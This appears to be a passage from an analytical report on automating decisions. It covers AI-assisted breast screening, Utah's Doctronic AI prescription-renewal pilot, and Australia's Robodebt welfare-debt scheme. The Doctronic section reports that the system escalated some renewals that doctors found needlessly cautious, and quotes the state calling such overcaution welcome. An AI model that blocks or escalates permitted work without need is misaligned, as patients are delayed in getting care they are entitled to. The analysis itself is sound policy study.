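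The trial's figures show a faint sign of this. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women showed 6.1 cancers found per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 with double reading. The final totals imply rates of about 7.2 and 4.5 among the remaining women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to work with the system and perhaps trusted it more. That would explain the rise with AI support but not the fall in the control group. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. EDITH can check this with far more data, since each centre runs all three arms. A steady fall in detection on the control days would be a warning, especially if centres outside the trial showed no such fall.

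How radiologists use the system probably also affects how well they keep their skills. MASAI's radiologists finished their own search before they turned on the AI system's marks, so they kept practising it. The expert also searches first in EDITH's second-reader arm, where the AI system looks at the images afterwards. In EDITH's other AI arm, the expert knows the AI system's rating beforehand and may search less hard when it is low. But searching first doesn't make up for reading fewer examinations. Eleven of MASAI's 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year, and a 44% cut in readings would leave a programme with either fewer radiologists or less practice for each.

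Having fewer radiologists would make software failures harder to handle. When Transpara failed to process the images of 342 women in MASAI, the women got standard double reading, which was easy to arrange because the hospital still had the staff for it. If the software went down across a whole programme that had adapted to AI support, the number of readings needed would immediately rise by about 80%. The programme could delay results for a few days, but a longer outage would force it to choose between a growing backlog and single reading without AI.

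Programmes could maintain their radiologists' skills much as the hypothetical office maintained its staff's, by continuing double reading without AI for a randomly chosen tenth of women. Based on MASAI's figures, the number of readings would then fall by about 40% instead of 44%.

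## Prescription renewals in Utah: moving from doctor review to AI alone

In the breast screening trials, radiologists still decide which women to recall. Utah has begun a pilot whose later phases are to go further, with an AI system renewing prescriptions before any doctor has looked at them.

Doctronic, a New York start-up, built the system. The company also offers free medical advice from a chatbot and video visits with doctors for $39. It signed an agreement with the state in October 2025, and the state announced the pilot in January 2026.

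Patients who take a drug for years need a new authorisation whenever their refills run out. In the human process, a clinician gives it, sometimes after an appointment and sometimes from a queue of requests. Patients who can't get the authorisation in time may stop taking a drug they need.

### What the system may renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 drugs eligible for renewal, including contraceptives, blood thinners and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The list excludes controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers. According to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), injectables and ADHD drugs don't qualify either. The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not start a new drug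 or change a dose.

A request goes through five steps:

1. The patient opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside verification company.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
3. The system looks the patient up in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a doctor.
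4. The system asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. The system compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or escalates the case to a doctor.

Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

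Step 4 relies on the patient's own account. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that Doctronic's system, unlike a pharmacist, can't measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

The agreement sets out a staged rollout in three phases:

- In phase 1, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. This was to last for the first 250 patients.
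- In phase 2, the system sends the renewals it approves straight to the pharmacy, and doctors review all of them afterwards. This covers the next 1,000 patients.
- In phase 3, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month and analyse the escalated cases every quarter.

Phase 1 is a hybrid process. From phase 2 onwards, the AI system approves renewals alone, and doctors decide only the escalated cases.

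The agreement specifies what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but not what results it must achieve. The state was stricter in its second pilot, in which Legion Health renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. For that pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires doctors' rate of agreement with the system to exceed 98% for the first 250 requests and 99% for the next 1,000.

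The original threshold of 250 patients was also low for 192 drugs, averaging little more than one patient per drug. The state has since tightened it. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now moves to phase 2 separately, after it reaches 250 prescriptions and the office approves.

### How the state set its rules aside

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals authorise prescriptions. In 2024 its legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend or adjust state rules for a single company. The agency that regulates the field, in this case the Division of Professional Licensing, must also approve. Each agreement with a company lasts up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice, by 12 months each time.

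Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* lists licensure, scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing among the areas of law affected. The Division promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice. It made a similar promise to any doctor who serves only as the named prescriber, relies on the system and has no contact with the patient. All other laws still apply, and the office may end the agreement at any time for any reason.

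The office aims to collect evidence before the legislature changes the law, so the company starts with little evidence of its own. In its proposal, Doctronic cited a study by its own scientists of 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations. The system's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. Diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

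Doctronic could easily have gotten such data by running the system silently on a few thousand renewal requests at an existing clinic and comparing its answers with the clinic's doctors' decisions. Phase 1 makes a similar comparison, but with the company's own patients and doctors.

### What the reviewing doctors found

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Press accounts say doctors agreed with either 91% or 97% of the recommended renewals, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains both figures. The first doctor to review each recommendation agreed in 91% of cases. In the other 9%, that doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

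For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out as follows:

| | Requests |
|---|---|
| **System recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| **System escalated the case** | **280** |
| Doctor agreed with escalating | 193 |
| Doctor found it overly cautious | 87 |

The 97% figure is more favorable to the system because the second review could raise its score but not lower it. A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned, but not the 655 that the first had accepted, and might have questioned some of those too.

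The first doctors' doubts also seem to have had some basis. Second doctors accepted only about two thirds of the renewals that first doctors had questioned. If the doubts had been arbitrary, that share should have been about 91%, the same as for renewals in general.

Doctors also disagree with each other, so 100% agreement is not a realistic target. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation for the medical licensing board, reports that clinicians agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. This is the right comparison, but the slides give no figures for it. A fair test would have two doctors judge the same random sample of requests without seeing the system's answers or each other's. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* says the state now expects companies to publish this kind of comparison every quarter.

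Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. If it contained 250 requests, the system would have recommended about 180 renewals, and the 95% confidence interval for the 91% agreement rate would be about 86% to 94%. That whole range is below the 98% that Legion Health must reach, although the two companies may measure agreement differently.

A false positive here is a renewal the patient should not have received, and a false negative is an unnecessary escalation. False negatives do little harm if a doctor picks up the case quickly. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's comment that overcaution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. That would probably also let through more renewals that doctors would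 question, so a retuned system should go through phase 1 again.

Phase 3 could save doctors a lot of time. They would handle the 280 escalated cases and audit up to 72 of the 720 approvals, for a total of at most 352 cases instead of 1,000. Phase 1 saves them almost no time because a doctor still reviews every case.

### What agreement doesn't measure

About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In cases where doctors disagreed with the system, Doctronic had rated the risk as minor to moderate at most.

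If doctors review 250 renewals and none leads to serious harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.2% on the rate of serious harm. A service that renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year could therefore still seriously harm up to 1,200 people a year. Completing phase 2 without serious harm would lower the bound to about 0.24%, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such renewals.

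Even the 1.2% applies only to the hybrid process. In phase 1 a doctor can stop a dangerous renewal before the patient gets the drug, so any lack of harm is partly due to the doctors. Any estimate of how the system would perform without a doctor has to come from the renewals that doctors stopped or questioned.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to Utah's medical licensing board that agreement rates alone do not establish that the system is safe to use independently. Several reasons support this view.

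The reviewing doctors judged each renewal on the information that the system had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a fall, or the system never asked about it, the doctor and the system would probably both wrongly approve renewing a blood thinner. High agreement therefore shows that the system reads the file as a doctor would, but not that the file is complete.

The reviewers also saw a finished recommendation, which exposed them to the automation bias that the College warns about. They worked for Doctronic, which has an interest in high agreement.

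Doctors' renewals may also not be a good standard. If doctors often renew a drug that a patient no longer needs, a system that copies them perfectly will do the same.

Better measures would include days without medicine, blood pressure after six months, hospital admissions and drug reactions. Doctronic could collect them by randomly assigning people who request a renewal to either the system or a prompt appointment with a doctor. The Swedish breast screening trial randomly assigned patients and followed them for two years, but the Utah pilot has no control group. Some harms of a bad renewal, such as slow kidney damage, would take months to appear, and patients might never connect them with the renewal.

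The benefits are equally uncertain. Three months in, the office wrote that it did not have "robust evidence on benefits", because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. It had anecdotes about service at all hours and in several languages. It is understandable to wait until the system seems safe before measuring benefits, but the state could then approve AI-only renewals before it knows whether they help anyone.

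### The state's assessment of May 2026

In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether the system should need access to a patient's medical record from their regular doctor. To answer this, the office had to compare the system with the process it would replace.

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received. A full record may also show that the patient's kidneys are failing, that their blood pressure is now too low on the current dose, or that a hospital stopped the drug last month while the old prescription stayed active.

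The office pointed out that many renewals happen without such a record. Clinicians covering for a colleague often approve requests from a queue, with little review of recent test results. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met. A Utah pharmacist may give an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. The office concluded that requiring a full record would hold the AI system to a standard that several existing services don't meet.

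This is the right kind of baseline. But the office conceded that national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are limited, and it had no error rate for any of the existing services. It compared the information available to each process but could not compare their error rates.

The office also admitted that the comparison is incomplete. An emergency doctor examines the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them, but a text conversation offers neither safeguard. The pilot covers chronic diseases, where the office acknowledged that missing records matter most because the decision depends on what has changed since the last prescription.

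The office's main answer was that the drug list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, which both need such monitoring. Earlier in the same memorandum, the office gave kidney tests for metformin as an example of what a full record adds, and it also mentioned thyroid tests.

It also cited estimates that failure to take prescribed drugs is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. The estimates show that the problem is large, but not how much of it faster renewals would solve. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription. That share includes patients who can't afford their medicine, and a renewal doesn't help them pay for it.

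The office set out three options:

- **Option A:** The system may renew only if it can retrieve the patient's record or the patient accepts a free telehealth appointment with one of Doctronic's clinicians.
- **Option B:** Doctronic must recommend one of these on the patient's first or second visit. Patients may decline, and the company records why.
- **Option C:** Nothing changes.

It chose option B, arguing that option A would add little safety and would shut out people who have trouble getting care. By one estimate, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Many of them realistically could not renew a prescription without the system.

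However, most of these people could still use the system under option A after a free appointment. It would exclude only those who declined the appointment or couldn't manage it. The office also thought option A would add little safety, partly because of phase 1's doctor review, which ends in phase 2. Option B therefore seems reasonable while doctors check every renewal, but the office should reconsider it before they stop.

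For some drugs, the office did in effect choose something close to option A. Members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about particular drugs, and the office proposed these changes:

| Drug | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots | Ask about bleeding before each refill; limit the first to 30 days; require a doctor's visit at about day 90, review twice a year and current laboratory results |
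| Prednisone and similar steroids | Never renew short courses without a doctor; require a visit at day 60 and then every quarter for long-term prednisone |
| Chlorthalidone, for blood pressure | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at day 90 |

Sorting drugs by risk makes more sense than applying one rule to all 192, because a mistaken renewal of an allergy spray rarely does much harm. The office has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches.

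The memorandum doesn't estimate the cost per renewal or discuss common-cause failures, in which one fault affects many patients. For example, an update could stop the system from recognising one dangerous combination of drugs, and it would renew prescriptions for every patient who takes both. Phase 3's audits might not catch this quickly. If the fault caused ten dangerous renewals a month, a random 5% sample would miss all ten in about 60% of months, and a 10% sample would miss them in about 35%. Doctronic could reduce this risk cheaply by running a fixed set of dangerous test cases after every update and auditing a larger share of renewals for the riskiest drugs.

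### The medical board's call for suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which licenses the state's doctors, learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, it called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter listing 11 members' names. The board argued that each renewal requires a clinical decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep refilling prescriptions without such an assessment may spend months or years on an outdated treatment. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, later supported the board.

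The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the Division and the AI office replied that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that patients would still need regular evaluations by a doctor, and that the board's role was advisory. They invited the board to examine the data and help assess future proposals.

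The reply is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, because phase 1 is arguably safer than a hurried renewal from a queue, but it doesn't establish whether the later phases will be safe. In June, the American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence showed them to be safe, effective and equitable.

The board's point about reassessment also leaves out patients who currently get no assessment. Doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check on other problems, so patients who have a doctor may lose those visits by using the system, while those without one would not. The state could find out which group uses the system more by asking each user whether they have a regular doctor.

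### Who is liable

Michelle Mello, who teaches law and health policy at Stanford, criticised the pilot in JAMA Health Forum in March 2026. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she objected to the limited evidence before launch, the lack of any plan for independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's findings, and the uncertainty about who is responsible for errors. TechTarget also reports that she warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor substantially changes an accepted product without facing the same scrutiny again.

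Her concern about liability was well founded. Under the agreement, patients keep their right to sue. But Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that its services create no doctor–patient relationship. The terms also capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. A patient who had a stroke after a prescription was wrongly renewed would first have had to overturn these terms in court.

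In its May memorandum, the office proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice clause and exempt AI renewals from both the cap and the denial of a doctor–patient relationship. The office now bars companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them either to carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI system or to insure themselves.

Every prescription goes out under the name of a licensed doctor. The office's FAQ page describes this doctor as an accountable practitioner and the licensing standards as "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the October 2025 agreement, in which the Division promised not to discipline a doctor who merely lends their name to AI renewals. Patients can still sue, but the threat of losing a licence, which normally makes doctors careful about what they sign, is much weaker.

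It is also unclear how a court would judge such a case. Under malpractice law, a court decides whether a clinician met the standard of care, but in phases 2 and 3 no clinician will have made the decision. Doctronic must log every decision point, which would at least help a patient show what information the system had when it approved the renewal.

The state has acted on several of Mello's other criticisms. It has published results and started an independent evaluation. Its slides for the medical board also list her as a member of its advisory group on AI in healthcare.

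### From refills to first prescriptions

Doctronic was still in phase 1 after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare. Its first term ended in October 2026, and continuing required a new decision from the office. Utah has therefore tested a hybrid process so far, and has published no results for AI-only renewals.

The state nevertheless expanded the programme that month. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) lists three additions: first prescriptions for acne, another refill service, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that all three could eventually operate without human review.

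Nolla Health runs the acne pilot, with prices from $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). Its system diagnoses the patient and chooses the treatment, which is harder than renewing a drug that a doctor has already chosen. But the possible harm is smaller, because the system may prescribe only low-risk drugs applied to the skin. It must turn away or escalate minors, severe cases, and anyone pregnant or breastfeeding. A wrong acne cream will usually do less damage than a wrong renewal of a blood thinner, so the choice of drug affects the risk more here than whether the prescription is new.

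The acne pilot's safeguards are stricter than Doctronic's original ones. At first, two independent doctors must approve every prescription. To move to the next stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement and no missed exclusions over hundreds of cases. A severe adverse event or critical system failure returns all cases to human review, which limits the damage from a common-cause failure once someone notices it.

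The rule about exclusions is weaker than it looks. If 30 of 300 applicants should be turned away, the system could catch all 30 and its true rate of missed exclusions could still be almost 10%. The company could test this much better by sending the system a few thousand invented applications that it should refuse.

The acne agreement's liability wording is narrower than Doctronic's. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) preserves remedies for users who are "physically harmed", while Doctronic's agreement refers to harm of any kind.

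The office now presents proposals to a working group of the medical board before approval, and outside evaluators will vet new ones. The state has asked the board to help assess about 40 more proposals.

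## Robodebt: Australia automates welfare debt without checking the method

The Australian government used the Robodebt scheme from 2015 to 2019 to calculate and collect supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The scheme used simple arithmetic rules and no machine learning. It is still relevant to decisions about AI because the government replaced officers' work with software that made the same mistake in case after case, a common-cause failure. A more advanced system programmed to do the same calculation would have made the same mistake.

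The Department of Human Services (DHS) designed and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the law on benefits. In 2022 a new government set up a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. It found that the scheme did not produce accurate results or comply with the Social Security Act.

### How officers checked incomes before

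Australian employers report each employee's annual pay to the tax office, and welfare recipients report their fortnightly earnings to DHS. DHS had compared the two sets of records for years, because a gap between them may mean someone under-reported their income.

In an account of the earlier process reproduced by the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. An officer read the file, then contacted the recipient to see whether there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to supply more specific pay information. DHS might raise a debt only after that.

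This was a hybrid process, in which computers found the discrepancies and officers decided what they meant. Officers rarely spread a person's income evenly over a period. When they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income had been steady, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

The process left most discrepancies unexamined. DHS proposed to "clean up" 860,000 of them, which would have taken officers 43 years at the old pace.

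Under Robodebt, the annual tax figure became the main evidence. Accounting Times' *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that DHS could use this figure to raise debts "although unconfirmed by the employer or the recipient". DHS wrote to recipients asking them to explain the discrepancy online. According to passages reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, if they didn't reply, accepted the tax figure or failed to explain the discrepancy, the software divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights under review. Nobody asked the employer for details, and in the online version no officer considered whether the result made sense.

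The change also moved the burden of proof. DHS had previously gathered evidence that a debt existed, but now recipients had to prove that it didn't. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some people needed payslips from jobs they had left more than five years earlier. Former casual workers also lacked DHS's legal power to demand pay records from employers.

### The averaging error

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends 13 fortnights on benefits. They correctly report earning nothing while on benefits. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year, and dividing that by 26 gives A$1,000 a fortnight.

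| Per fortnight | In work (13 fortnights) | On benefits (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Earnings reported to DHS | none required | A$0 |
| Apparently undeclared | none | A$1,000 |

The person therefore seems to have hidden A$13,000, although they earned nothing while on benefits. The debt depends on how quickly benefits fall as income rises. Under hypothetical rules, a benefit of A$500 a fortnight might fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 that fortnight. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce the benefit by A$450, so over 13 fortnights the software would calculate a debt of A$5,850 for someone who owes nothing.

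The software often averaged income over the employment period the employer reported, rather than over the whole year. Accurate dates would remove the error in this example, but they would not help a casual worker who had ten shifts one fortnight and none the next.

Averaging can also make a real debt look smaller. If someone earned an undeclared A$2,000 in each of their 13 fortnights on benefits and nothing in the rest of the year, averaging over the year would assign only half of that income to the fortnights on benefits.

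The method works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people claim benefits because their earnings have stopped or vary. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, makes this point in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. He adds that students are especially exposed to this error because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. A student who works full-time over the summer and then claims benefits during term is much like the person in the table.

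DHS had evidence of the problem before it launched the scheme. In 2014 it compared debts calculated by the new method, averaging, with debts calculated manually, and just over 95% differed. This figure doesn't show how large the differences were or how many averaged debts were too high, but DHS should have paused the project until someone had examined the differences.

### The proposal that Cabinet approved

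DHS officials developed the idea in 2014 under pressure to find savings. That year, DSS lawyers advised that a debt calculated by averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework", because the law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. In January 2015 a DSS official repeated the objection in an email, which the department's deputy secretary later agreed was unequivocal.

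DHS responded by changing the description of the scheme. According to the Attorney-General's Department, a senior DHS official removed the words "smoothing" and "averaging" from a draft brief for the minister, along with any mention of the need for new legislation. The final brief did mention legislation but didn't make clear that averaging was the reason. The version that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 left out averaging and said there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The committee approved it on 25 March.

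The savings estimate rested on several assumptions that turned out to be wrong:

- DHS overestimated how many debts it would find and how large they would be on average.
- It expected far more people to respond to its letters than did.
- It expected almost all reviews to take place online, with little work for staff.
- It assumed that the existing law allowed it to raise the debts.

The old process may help explain the first error. Officers had picked the 20,000 files most likely to contain large overpayments, so the remaining files would yield fewer and smaller debts. Anyone who projected the officers' results onto all 860,000 discrepancies would have overestimated the total debt.

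DHS tested the second assumption in a pilot in May and June 2015, with 1,000 recipients in one phase and 1,600 in the other. About 60% did not respond. This should have changed the plan, because people who didn't respond were likely to get an averaged debt. A draft brief on the pilot never reached the head of the department. Officials later defended averaging as a "last resort", but it would be used often if most people didn't answer the letter. In the three financial years from 2017–18, DHS used averaging in 52% to 66% of debt calculations.

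DHS measured success in a way that made errors harder to see. When Robodebt wrongly demanded A$5,850 and the person paid, DHS counted the money as a saving. A less accurate method could therefore appear more profitable until the government had to return the money. Errors are easier to notice when software wrongly rejects a claim, because the claimant complains and the office may have to pay.

### Warnings after the launch

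DHS began in July 2015 with a version in which staff still handled the cases, then launched the online system in July 2016. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisors in early 2016 that the process could not gather the information needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. In January 2017 she wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS. The Royal Commission found that Campbell did not engage with Taylor's concerns.

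By then, critics were publicly disputing the scheme's accuracy. About 80% of the letters sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% an error rate. DHS rejected that description. The critics' figure understated the errors, because it treated every averaged debt as correct. Someone who owed nothing but missed the letter would have been counted in the 80%. In the next version of the scheme, about 48% of the people who got a letter had no debt raised against them.

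The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, set aside several debts based on averaging in 2016 and 2017. On 8 March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney, a law professor, decided that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment. He directed DHS to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records, which it had the power to obtain. DHS lawyers saw no grounds for appeal, but DHS kept averaging other people's incomes. Those people had no way of knowing about the ruling because the tribunal did not publish such decisions.

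An appeal normally corrects a single decision, which is enough when an officer has misread a file. But Carney had found a fault in the method, which affected everyone whose income DHS had averaged. An agency that automates decisions needs a rule that when an appeal against the method succeeds, the system stops until somebody has checked the other cases.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, had the best chance to stop the scheme. When the Ombudsman asked in early 2017 for the legal basis of averaging, DSS first withheld its 2014 advice, then sent it with the false explanation that DHS had since adjusted the process. The Ombudsman's April 2017 report concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and both departments cited it in their defence for years.

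Two recipients, Masterton and Amato, challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. The government tried to settle both cases without a ruling on averaging. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that the method was unlawful. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November and closed the scheme in June 2020.

The yearly sum for the hypothetical office was based on the assumption that staff would stop a fault once they found it. DHS had evidence of the fault in 2014, but the scheme used averaging until late 2019. Better monitoring would have made little difference unless someone outside DHS could see the results and halt the scheme.

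### Promised savings and actual costs

The Royal Commission's figures cover the eight financial years from 2014–15 to 2021–22, and the government accepted its figure for the net cost.

| | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Savings budgeted | 4,772 |
| Savings delivered (estimate) | 406 |
| Cost of implementing, running, suspending and winding back the scheme | 971 |
| Net cost | 565 |

The scheme delivered about 9% of the promised savings and cost more than twice as much as it saved. The cost was high partly because the online system worked so badly that DHS had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries.

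Press reports give other totals, partly because the totals cover different things. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts the promised savings at A$1.5 billion over five years, but that figure is for a package of measures that included the scheme. Later budgets expanded the scheme.

The government also had to return money. AAP News' *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each, and that the 2020 class-action settlement was A$1.2 billion. Money magazine lists A$1.2 billion for settling debts and a separate A$112 million in compensation. These sums should not simply be added to the net cost, because the Royal Commission's chapter on costs already covers the settlement and the cancelled debts.

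A second settlement, of A$475 million, came after the Royal Commission reported. Adding it to the net cost gives a total of about A$1.04 billion.

The government could have tested the business case by having an officer recalculate a random sample of 20 averaged debts from payslips, which would have taken a few weeks. If 95% of averaged debts differ from the correct amount, about 19 of the 20 should have been wrong. The results would also have shown how much of the promised money people really owed.

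### What happened to the people affected

The Royal Commission found that many recipients suffered severe and lasting effects from being wrongly accused of owing money. They described distress, anxiety, financial hardship and a loss of trust in government. DHS could withhold money from benefits, and it passed debts to private collectors, who earned a commission on what they recovered. From 2018 some people also faced interest charges or a ban on leaving the country until they dealt with their debt.

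The mothers of two young men who died by suicide gave evidence about what the scheme had done to their sons. The Royal Commission identified another death that appeared to have resulted from a letter sent in 2017 and was confident that there were more. Services Australia, the agency that replaced DHS, could not say how many. The Royal Commission accepted that it is hard to see how anyone could collect such figures reliably.

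DHS marked vulnerable people's files so that it could treat them differently, but it missed many of them. It decided that recently leaving prison or having heavy caring responsibilities was not relevant to these reviews. During at least part of the scheme, it offered staff help only to people with a current mark, not to those with only older ones. People in a mental health crisis are also less likely to answer a letter or find old payslips, so those least able to cope with a false debt were probably among the most likely to receive one.

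Staff suffered too. One told the Royal Commission that they had heard several suicide attempts over the phone and were later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder.

The government's accounts do not include any of this harm. If it were valued at an average of A$1,000 for each of the 381,000 people who paid money they did not owe, it would add A$381 million to the scheme's cost, almost as much as the scheme saved.

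### What the method caused and what officials caused

Averaging would have produced false debts for people with irregular incomes even if every official had been honest and the scheme had been legal. If Parliament had changed the law in 2015 to allow averaging, the person in the example would have lawfully owed A$5,850 for income they never had while on benefits.

Automation was not the sole cause of the false debts. Staff handled the cases in the first version of the scheme, and DHS's use of averaging still rose dramatically. In 2017 the minister, Alan Tudge, restored a manual step before any debt calculation that used averaging, but this did not fix the problem because staff were still applying the same method. A human reviewer can catch an error only if they have the evidence and the authority to reach a different answer, and here that would have required getting the employer's pay records.

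The Royal Commission nevertheless called the removal of the human element at the outset "a key factor in the harm". That is compatible with what happened in the manual version, because automation allowed DHS to send far more demands than its officers could have checked, and it removed the conversation in which an officer might have learned that someone had lost their job halfway through the year.

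Officials' conduct explains why the scheme got through Cabinet and why it lasted so long. The Royal Commission found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by early 2017. Debts raised after that were wrong because of the method, but DHS kept raising them because people in government concealed the problem or chose not to look into it. Tudge's use of recipients' personal information in the media, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of power, was a harm unrelated to the software.

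The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the resulting report, found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of DHS had intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson of DSS had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The investigators had too little admissible evidence to refer either of them for prosecution. They found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Campbell and Scott Morrison, the minister who had taken the proposal to Cabinet. The Royal Commission had criticised Campbell and Morrison, but it was not applying the legal definition of corruption.

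The conduct matters to an organisation considering automation because it defeated the safeguards. DHS had lawyers, auditors, a tribunal and an Ombudsman, but most of them depended on information from the departments they were meant to check. An honest department would probably have stopped sooner, but stopping a dishonest one requires someone who can get the data without its help.

### Rules for automated decisions

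The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation. It said people should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain in plain language how their systems work, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. It also recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

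Publishing the rules might have been enough here, since anyone who knows that the software divides annual income by 26 can work out the error by hand. Publishing them would help less with a machine-learning system, whose rules may be too complex to read. The power to audit matters more for such a system, because an auditor can test its decisions against correct ones without understanding how it reached them.

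Other recommendations dealt with how the scheme was approved. Budget proposals should state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on this. Departments should give the finance department a written record of the assumptions behind promised savings. They should also consult frontline staff when designing new programmes. Such consultation might have brought out Taylor's objections before the launch.

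Services Australia reports that the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, fully or in principle. This committed it to very little on automated decisions, because the two recommendations about them asked it only to consider acting. *Австралия начала регулировать «цифровых чиновников»* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that three years later, in July 2026, the government ordered work on a federal framework covering accuracy and fairness. The Attorney-General is to lead the work, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

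Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would require agencies to assess risks, explain automated decisions to the people affected and keep a human accountable. It would also ban unlawful automation and, with some exceptions, the automation of decisions that call for discretion.

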